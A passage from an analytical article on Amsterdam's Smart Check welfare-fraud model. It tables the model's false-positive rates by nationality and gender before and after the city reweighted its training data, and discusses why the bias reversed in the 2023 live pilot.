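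The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flags. For the first version of the model, the results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens were:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first three rows don't need outcomes for unflagged people, so they are reliable if the experts judged the flagged cases well. The false positive rate is less certain, because it depends on how many unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications. Checking a random sample of unflagged applications would have shown roughly how many.

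The city then reweighted the training data. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the opposite among people whose applications had not deserved investigation. It then tried the new model on live applications.

| | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Women, and apparently applicants with Dutch nationality |
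| First model | Non-Dutch citizens (30% more often than Dutch citizens) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often as those with a Western one) |
| Reweighted model, before the live pilot | Western and non-Western applicants almost equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and applicants with Dutch nationality |

Innocent full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than other innocent people, and reweighting also had the side effect of widening that gap.

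In the pilot, the model led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers had picked. The city abandoned the model in November 2023. The official Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the system as out of use, but still includes the city's earlier statement that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to the entry, the pilot ran from April to July 2023, whereas Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

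Nobody has established why the direction of the bias changed. The threshold was probably too low for a population with far fewer suspicious cases than the training data, which would explain why the model flagged too many people overall, but not why Dutch applicants were now worse off. The applicants may have changed, the correction may have gone too far, or the caseworkers may have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences.

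Smart Check is the only one of these three systems whose predictions could clearly have shown bias reversal, because it learned from cases that officials had selected. The results from its first version loosely fit the theory. Caseworkers had wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, and the model trained on past investigations wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The theory predicts higher scores for non-Dutch applicants if caseworkers had required stronger grounds to investigate them. But the same figures could also arise if more non-Dutch applications really had problems, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the two groups' results at one level of τ.

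The reweighting comes closer to an experiment. It gave a group's unsuccessful investigations more weight and its successful ones less, which lowered the group's hit rate in the training data. A higher τ has the same effect in Rambachan and Roth's model. After the reweighting, the city's model wrongly flagged relatively fewer people from that group. This supports the claim that hit rates in the training data affect predictions, but it provides no evidence that more biased caseworkers would have lowered the hit rate, because the city's analysts changed it themselves.

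No study of these three systems observed the same system under different degrees of human bias. Other agencies may not have looked for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.
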